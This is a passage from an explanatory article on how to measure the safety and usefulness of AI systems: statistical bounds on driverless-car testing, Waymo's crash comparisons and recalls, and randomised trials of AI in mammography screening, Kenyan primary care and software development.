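*n* = ln(19/9)/(*p* − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the 275 million in the classical calculation. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence in the car, the same steps give 476 million. The two methods give the same figure when the prior confidence is just under 50%.

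The reduction in miles comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who believes the 90% statement is 90% confident before the first mile that the car is safer than human drivers, and the 69 million miles raise that confidence only to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from checking a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, and from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. A regulator who doesn't accept that evidence has no reason to accept 69 million miles as enough. The method also cannot support a claim of any rate lower than ε, however far the cars drive.

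The formula of Zhao and colleagues is also very sensitive to failures. Applied to the human rate, it requires about 1.56 billion miles after a single death, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation. The requirement is so high because a death changes the worst-case prior. That prior now places the 90% belief at a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, the lowest that the example allows, and a death is strong evidence against a rate that low. Raising that floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to about 920 million miles, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure directly.

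### When tests are correlated

All these calculations assume that each mile is an independent test. A hundred miles on one dry motorway aren't independent, because they test the car in much the same conditions. Failures can also come in bursts, for example when a sudden change in conditions makes a car err several times in a row.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for an assessor's doubt that test results are independent. Its model adds one unknown, the probability that a failure follows a failure, and the assessor states how likely it is that successive results are positively correlated. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the system fails at most 4.7 times in 100,000. With a prior doubt about independence of only 0.35%,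 the strongest claim at the same confidence is that it fails at most once in ten tests.

More failure-free tests can even reduce confidence in a safety claim. If an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, a system that fails exactly that often has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million tests in a row. But if test results are perfectly correlated, a much worse system that passes the first test will pass all the others. Even if the assessor initially gave this second possibility only a 0.35% chance, after a million clean tests it outweighs the original 75% by about 100 to 1.

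Perfect correlation can stand for ordinary flaws in the testing. For example, the inputs may all have been easy, or the oracle may be missing failures. The assessor needs separate evidence to rule these out. A few failures can help by showing that the results aren't perfectly correlated, but the system then needs many more failure-free runs to make up for them. Confidence also doesn't collapse this way if the system could plausibly be free of faults, but Salako and Zhao don't consider that plausible for driverless cars.

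The quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when a car should intervene, for instance by braking. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. They found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Logs that distinguish the two kinds of failure are hard to produce, because once the car has braked, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

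### Carrying evidence across updates

Commercial fleets can now drive distances that they could not feasibly drive in 2016. Waymo's cars had passed 200 million miles with no human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), but the 648 crashes it analyses from June 2025 to April 2026 involved three versions of the software. The zero-failure bound assumes that the car does not change. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that the standard methods treat any change to the system or its surroundings as cancelling the earlier evidence, and it is impractical for a maker to start again after every release.

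The objection has some force even when the update is a repair. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix other than running the new version for a long time. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that after a death the maker would have to redesign the car, which could make the fatality data obsolete.

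One reply is that a simple safety subsystem, which the update doesn't change, may prevent most serious accidents and so keep their overall rate roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues offer this only as a first approximation. An update to the driving software changes which dangerous situations the subsystem must handle, and the subsystem may handle the new ones less well.

A more general approach is for the assessor to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old, and to include that confidence in the conservative calculation. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% certain, it has to drive about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if they are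 80% certain, about 170 million.

The last figure is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor had a 90% prior belief that the old version was 100 times safer than human drivers, but has replaced it for the new version with the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

Oddly, this kind of belief also means that, beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles by the old version reduce confidence in the new one. Suppose the assessor knows only that cars built by the new method usually turn out at least as safe as cars built by the old method. If one old car then builds up an extraordinary record, it is probably one of the rare excellent ones, and a typical new car may well be worse.

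Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid the problem with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe that the new version is probably at least as safe as the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. For example, the update might only add an independent monitor that can stop the car. If the monitor works as intended, the old version would also have had every accident that the new one has. Clean miles by the old version then always help, but only up to a limit. If the assessor is 90% sure of the improvement, even an endless clean record for the old version gives no more than 90% confidence in the new one. Confidence above 90% has to come from the new version's own miles.

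The assumption is easiest to defend for an added safeguard and much harder for a retrained neural network, because one training run can change the car's response to thousands of situations, and nobody can list the failures it has added or removed.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) quantify how much old evidence is worth when only the surroundings change. They criticise the usual practice of either reusing earlier evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and wants to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios (short stretches of driving).

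After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would. Roughly eight old winter scenarios therefore provide as much evidence as one new summer scenario. This ratio gets worse as the winter record grows, because confidence levels off. The calculation assumes the car's software stays the same, and the researchers leave updates to future work.

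## What driverless cars in service have shown

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, these taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, making the service the largest public field trial of an opaque system acting on its own. The system under test includes some people, because the software can request advice in confusing situations from a remote assistant, who doesn't steer the car.

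On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The page gives percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the totals follow from those:

| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
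| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

The percentages for each city imply the same three serious crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, with none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

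### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers start from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where the taxis have driven little so far.

The comparison between Waymo's taxis and human drivers uses crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two private cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a taxi and a private car adds one crashed vehicle to Waymo's total. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the crash rate would make the taxis look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

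Waymo next corrects for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 actual crashes. Waymo applies this correction to the figure for all injuries but not to those for serious injuries or airbag deployments, for which it has no comparable estimate. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The national estimate may also be wrong for a particular city.

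The last step adjusts for where the taxis drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice per million miles in its suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving there, the fairer benchmark is 4.8, the average for human drivers with the same split. Waymo makes this calculation over small map areas. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

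### How much three crashes can show

Three serious crashes is a small count, and the same cars could easily have had one or six over the same distance. If crashes are independent and the long-run average for that distance is *m*, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* crashes as exp(−*m*)*m*ᵏ/*k*!.

The upper end of the 95% interval is the average at which three crashes or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

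exp(−*m*)(1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6) = 0.025, which gives *m* ≈ 8.8.

The lower end is about 0.6, the average at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. Compared with 58 crashes for human drivers, a range of 0.6 to 8.8 is 85% to 99% fewer, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

The interval is calculated as if both the 58 and the three were exact, but the three may still rise. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, because the human figures also come from police reports. Until it obtains the report, it marks the case "unknown". In June 2026 an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo taxi that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to Waymo's federal filing, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo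 autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's published figures through March 2026 also imply three serious crashes, so the count doesn't seem to include the Scottsdale crash. Adding it would give four crashes and an interval of 1.1 to 10.2, or 82% to 98% fewer.

### Which crashes a person would have reported

The company's own analysis needs an outside check, which is difficult mainly because robotaxi operators and human drivers report different things. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, the order covered almost any contact. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers in California and Texas have to report damage only above $1,000, and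 many don't report even that.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that companies must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. They must report one with less damage only if it involved a single vehicle or if their own vehicle hit the other. No crash records for human drivers follow such a rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its rate of minor damage with theirs. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or an airbag deployment.

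Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the mismatch in *Rise of the machines* by reading the reports. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records for July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which a human was driving, and incidents that were hardly crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

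For each of these incidents, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on its side. They ignored the cost of the sensors because a light knock can break one. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed any case where this didn't happen. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577.

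These answers fit what the police did. The federal data record police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo's cars, because no other company published its mileage. They counted 64 reportable crashes in 50 million driverless miles, including those rated "maybe" reportable, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

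The judgements are subjective, but many of them would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. The researchers answered "no" for 308 of its driverless incidents, and 139 of those answers would have to be wrong for the two rates to be equal. Counting only the 25 firm "yes" cases would have given a reduction of 88%.

The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.93 over the same distance. The Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could have been from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million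 miles in Austin, and the company reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the benchmark.

The disagreement is larger in San Francisco, and it is about how often human drivers crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35% fewer reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Human drivers have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles in IIHS's data, but 6.7 in Waymo's benchmark. Part of the gap exists because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes, without which its figure would be 4.6. Much of the rest is probably because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets where its taxis are busiest.

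Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco through June 2026 was 0.67 per million miles, about half the lower IIHS benchmark of 1.3. Even this comparison is biased against Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate is lower than either benchmark, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which one is used.

### Why the record does not settle the death rate

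Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for one. According to Reyes Law's *Has Waymo caused a fatal crash*, three fatal crashes had involved its vehicles through August 2026, and nobody has proved that Waymo caused any of them. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo taxi. A passenger in another car died, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, covers a crash in August 2026, after the period of the published data, so at most two of the fatal crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles in that data.

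In data from Teoh and colleagues, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is about twice the national death rate used for the mileage calculations, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been in about six fatal crashes.

The difference between two and six could be due to chance, since a fleet with an average of six would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for a count of two extends to 7.2, so it includes the human rate. With the Dallas crash included, the fleet would need about 400 million miles in total, without another fatal crash, before the interval excluded that rate. The human figure is also rough, since it comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities.

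Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and ran the company's software in a simulation of each. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study can show that the software avoids known human mistakes, but it can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause, because the sample contains only crashes that humans had.

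### What the comparison leaves out

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate below this benchmark doesn't by itself make a car safe, though the benchmark is the right comparison for judging the effect of replacing ordinary driving with driverless taxis.

Nobody knows how many miles impaired drivers cover, so nobody can calculate the exact injury crash rate for other human drivers. That rate would be lowest if impaired drivers covered no distance. Even on that assumption, removing impaired drivers' crashes would bring the human rate down to Waymo's only if they made up 82% of human drivers' injury crashes. That share seems far too high, although impaired drivers may well explain a substantial part of the difference.

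Better cars explain little of Waymo's lower claim rate. An insurance study over 25.3 million miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, found that Waymo had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Compared with only the latest generation of human-driven cars, the figures were 86% and 90%.

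Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car without occupants. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect on severity using federal reports from all operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The adjustment is imperfect because a car carrying a passenger may take different roads from one returning to its depot.

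That result concerns injuries per crash, and Waymo also has fewer crashes. Waymo argues that airbag deployments are a better measure, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that deploy an airbag are down 82%, the same as for injuries, which suggests that empty seats aren't the main reason for Waymo's lower injury rate.

Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Crash records do leave out some harms. If a driverless taxi blocked an ambulance and a patient died because of the delay, federal crash data would probably not include the death, because the taxi would not have hit anyone. Human drivers block ambulances too, so a fair comparison would need the rate for both human drivers and driverless taxis.

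The record also covers just one company. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, but Cruise published no mileage from which to calculate a crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It later reached a settlement with NHTSA over its failure to report that crash fully. Incomplete reporting is a potential weakness in every operator's data, because researchers depend on the companies to describe their own crashes.

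Because the mileage was missing, Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, using a language model to sort the crash descriptions into federal categories. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. But doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged, so this method can't show whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers.

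### School buses and construction zones

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and Waymo's taxis did stop. But the new software sometimes determined that the taxi was in the bus's way, and the taxi then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Earlier versions also had a rule against obstructing buses, but it had not caused this behaviour, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

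Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its taxis illegally passing a school bus on September 22. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) told Waymo on behalf of NHTSA that the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes by late November and had asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and filed a formal recall in December. No taxi had hit anyone, so the fault did not show up in the crash figures.

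Even a more dangerous version of the school bus fault might hardly have shown up in the crash statistics. Suppose that a taxi encounters a stopped school bus once in 100,000 miles, and that one in 1,000 of these encounters seriously injures a child. This would add 0.01 serious crashes per million miles and roughly double Waymo's rate. The total would still be 90% below the human benchmark, but parents in Austin would have good reason to want the cars off the road.

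After the update, school officials in Austin reported at least three more cases of taxis passing school buses, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a later case in Austin from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On January 12, 2026, a taxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the taxi drove past. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving software alone would have missed the assistant's mistake.

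A second fault appeared on freeways in the spring of 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed its procedures. On May 18 seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. This was its sixth recall, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The fifth, in May, came after taxis drove into flooded roads.

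Twelve of these 13 construction-zone events happened on two days. Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones. Because their failures are correlated, millions of miles without incident elsewhere are weak evidence of how the fleet will handle a newly closed lane. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it would not have caught this fault.

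## Controlled trials of AI systems used by people

Many AI systems, unlike Waymo's taxis, only advise a person, who then decides what to do. Comparing people who choose to use such a system with people who don't can give a misleading picture of its effect, because the two groups may have differed to begin with.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists who had adopted coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs for a user) by March 2026 produced more research than those who hadn't. In an experiment with researchers who had not yet adopted one, Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its own agent, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

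The early adopters may already have been more productive. But six months may also be too short to turn an extra project into a paper, and the two groups in the experiment did not differ much in their use of AI. For example, 34% of the researchers with access used it to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group.

### What a control group holds constant

A control group does not use the AI system, or uses a different version of it, while everything else stays as similar as possible. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups differ only by chance in age, skill, motivation and every other trait, including those that nobody measured. A trial that randomly sent each Waymo passenger either a driverless taxi or one with a driver would need no adjustment for place or time of day.

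The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that field trials of AI vary greatly in their methods, number of users and documentation. Controlled trials also vary in what they hold constant:

| Design | What differs | What stays the same | What the design can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Who judges the case | The cases | How people respond to the AI's advice |
| A/B test | The version of the system | The period and, on average, the users | Whether either version is better than none |
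| Randomised by patient | How staff handle the patient | The staff and, on average, the patients | Habits that staff carry over from one patient to the next |
| Randomised by task | Whether the worker may use AI | The worker and, on average, the tasks | Tasks that the worker keeps out of the trial |
| Randomised by clinician or clinic | Whether the clinician has the AI | The period and, on average, the clinicians | Chance differences between a small number of clinicians |

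In silent running, the AI processes live cases alongside current practice, but nobody acts on its output. A hospital could have software assess every X-ray without showing the result to the radiologist, and later compare both judgements with the patient's diagnosis. The AI's mistakes can't harm anyone during the trial. However, to learn whether radiologists would follow the software's correct warnings and reject its false ones, the hospital needs a trial in which they see its output.

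### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. According to Lund University, the MASAI trial tested a procedure in which software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, in equal numbers, to this procedure or the standard one.

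When a radiologist sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram, nobody yet knows whether the woman has cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) addressed this oracle problem by waiting and counting interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due.

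HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is about 82 cancers against 93, a ratio of 0.88. The standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is approximately

√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15.

The 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from about 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It was designed to show, and did show, that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the confidence interval is also consistent with no reduction.

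The evidence that screening with AI found more cancers is stronger. Screening without AI caught 73.8% of the cancers (its sensitivity), according to epocrates. If it missed 93, it must have caught about 262. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found 29% more cancers with AI. That would be about 338, for a sensitivity of about 80%. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031). Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

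The detection figures alone would have suggested a larger benefit than the trial has shown so far. Screening with AI caught about 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm.

A test on archived mammograms could have estimated how many known cancers the software flags, but not how carefully radiologists read a mammogram when the software has rated it low-risk and no colleague will check it. The trial included that change in workflow, and in its first analysis the reading work was 44% lower. Results about as good as before, with much less reading, may be reason enough for a screening programme short of radiologists to adopt the software.

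### A language model in Nairobi clinics

Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinician named Njeri nearly sent a sick child home, but referred him to a specialist after an AI tool checked her work. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her story shows that the tool can help, but not how often it helps or misleads.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a decision support tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics that Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. As an officer types notes, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o checks them and shows a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. The officer can ignore the advice.

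The researchers randomised officers instead of patients, because an officer who had learned something from the tool could not forget it for the next patient. They gave the tool to 52 officers and left 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients.

Randomising by officer makes each patient less informative, since patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes. If each officer sees *m* patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the trial needs

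1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times as many patients as one that randomises them individually. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a multiplier of 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.006. On that assumption, 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or a missed diagnosis. Doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in. They found treatment failures in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI.

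The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, and the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 1.08 times as high as without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and between clinics, the odds were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so even the direction of the result depends on the statistical model. The groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. For instance, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If failures are more common at such a clinic whoever treats the patient, the raw comparison is biased against the AI. Randomising 103 officers balances the groups much less reliably than randomising 105,934 women.

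The absolute estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

Earlier evidence had looked better. In tests on written case descriptions, language models had matched or outperformed clinicians at some diagnostic tasks. A study of about 40,000 visits in the same network had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so better notes don't necessarily mean better care.

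The gap exists partly because officers often didn't take the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

There was also little room for improvement, since about 98% of patients had no treatment failure without the tool and Penda already ran regular audits and peer reviews. Recovery depends on many things outside the clinic as well.

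The trial can't rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true odds could be 70% lower with AI or almost twice as high. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the trial team decided not to extend it.

Researchers can instead investigate each serious event for signs that the tool contributed to it. Independent reviewers did this for all 33 hospitalisations and deaths among enrolled patients and attributed none to the AI. This works best when the tool's influence leaves a trace, such as a wrong dose that an officer copied. It is less likely to find a case where a green signal stopped an officer from thinking further. For harms too rare for either method, health services have to keep monitoring the tool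 in use. As with the driverless car fleets, the rarer the harm, the more use they have to observe to detect it.

### Software developers with and without AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks instead of people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

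The researchers measured the percentage change in completion time,

*S* = (average time with AI allowed)/(average time without AI) − 1,

and used the forecasts to adjust for how difficult the tasks were. They found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected to take 24% less time with AI. After the trial, they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

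Earlier experiments had found that AI made developers 21% or 56% faster, but on artificial tasks. One task was to write a very basic web server, a common exercise that probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. The developers in the METR trial worked on projects they already knew well, which had strict quality standards and an average of 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models.

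The trial used AI tools from February to June 2025, which are now far out of date. METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

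METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusal more likely. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Each of these choices removes cases in which AI probably helps most, so the trial probably understates the benefit.

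*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data. The adjusted figure relies on assumptions chosen to favour the AI, and it is only a guess about people and tasks that the trial did not observe.

Researchers can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI but varying which model they get. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI best. However, the pilot doesn't show how using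 either model compares with working without AI.

Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps them, or study the work they produce. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and found a median self-reported speed-up of three times. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Such answers are weak evidence of how much AI helps, because developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

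Kwa (2026) instead starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, total research output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Kwa gives a best guess of about 2.5 times and notes that others at METR disagree.

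A company can produce more code without finishing much more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of completed tasks hardly rose, and Chen and Stratton rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code had to wait for colleagues' review, and more of it needed revision. A trial that times individual developers can miss this kind of bottleneck. However, the comparison between firms is not randomised, and relies on the assumption that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way.

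### How users affect measured performance

A controlled trial of an AI tool measures the tool and its user together, so a weak result can come from either. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. That summer, the research group Active Site tested whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to have either access to the models or only the internet, and observed them for eight weeks.

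The models did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. METR (2026) reports in an essay on the trial that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. More experienced users might have got more out of the same models.

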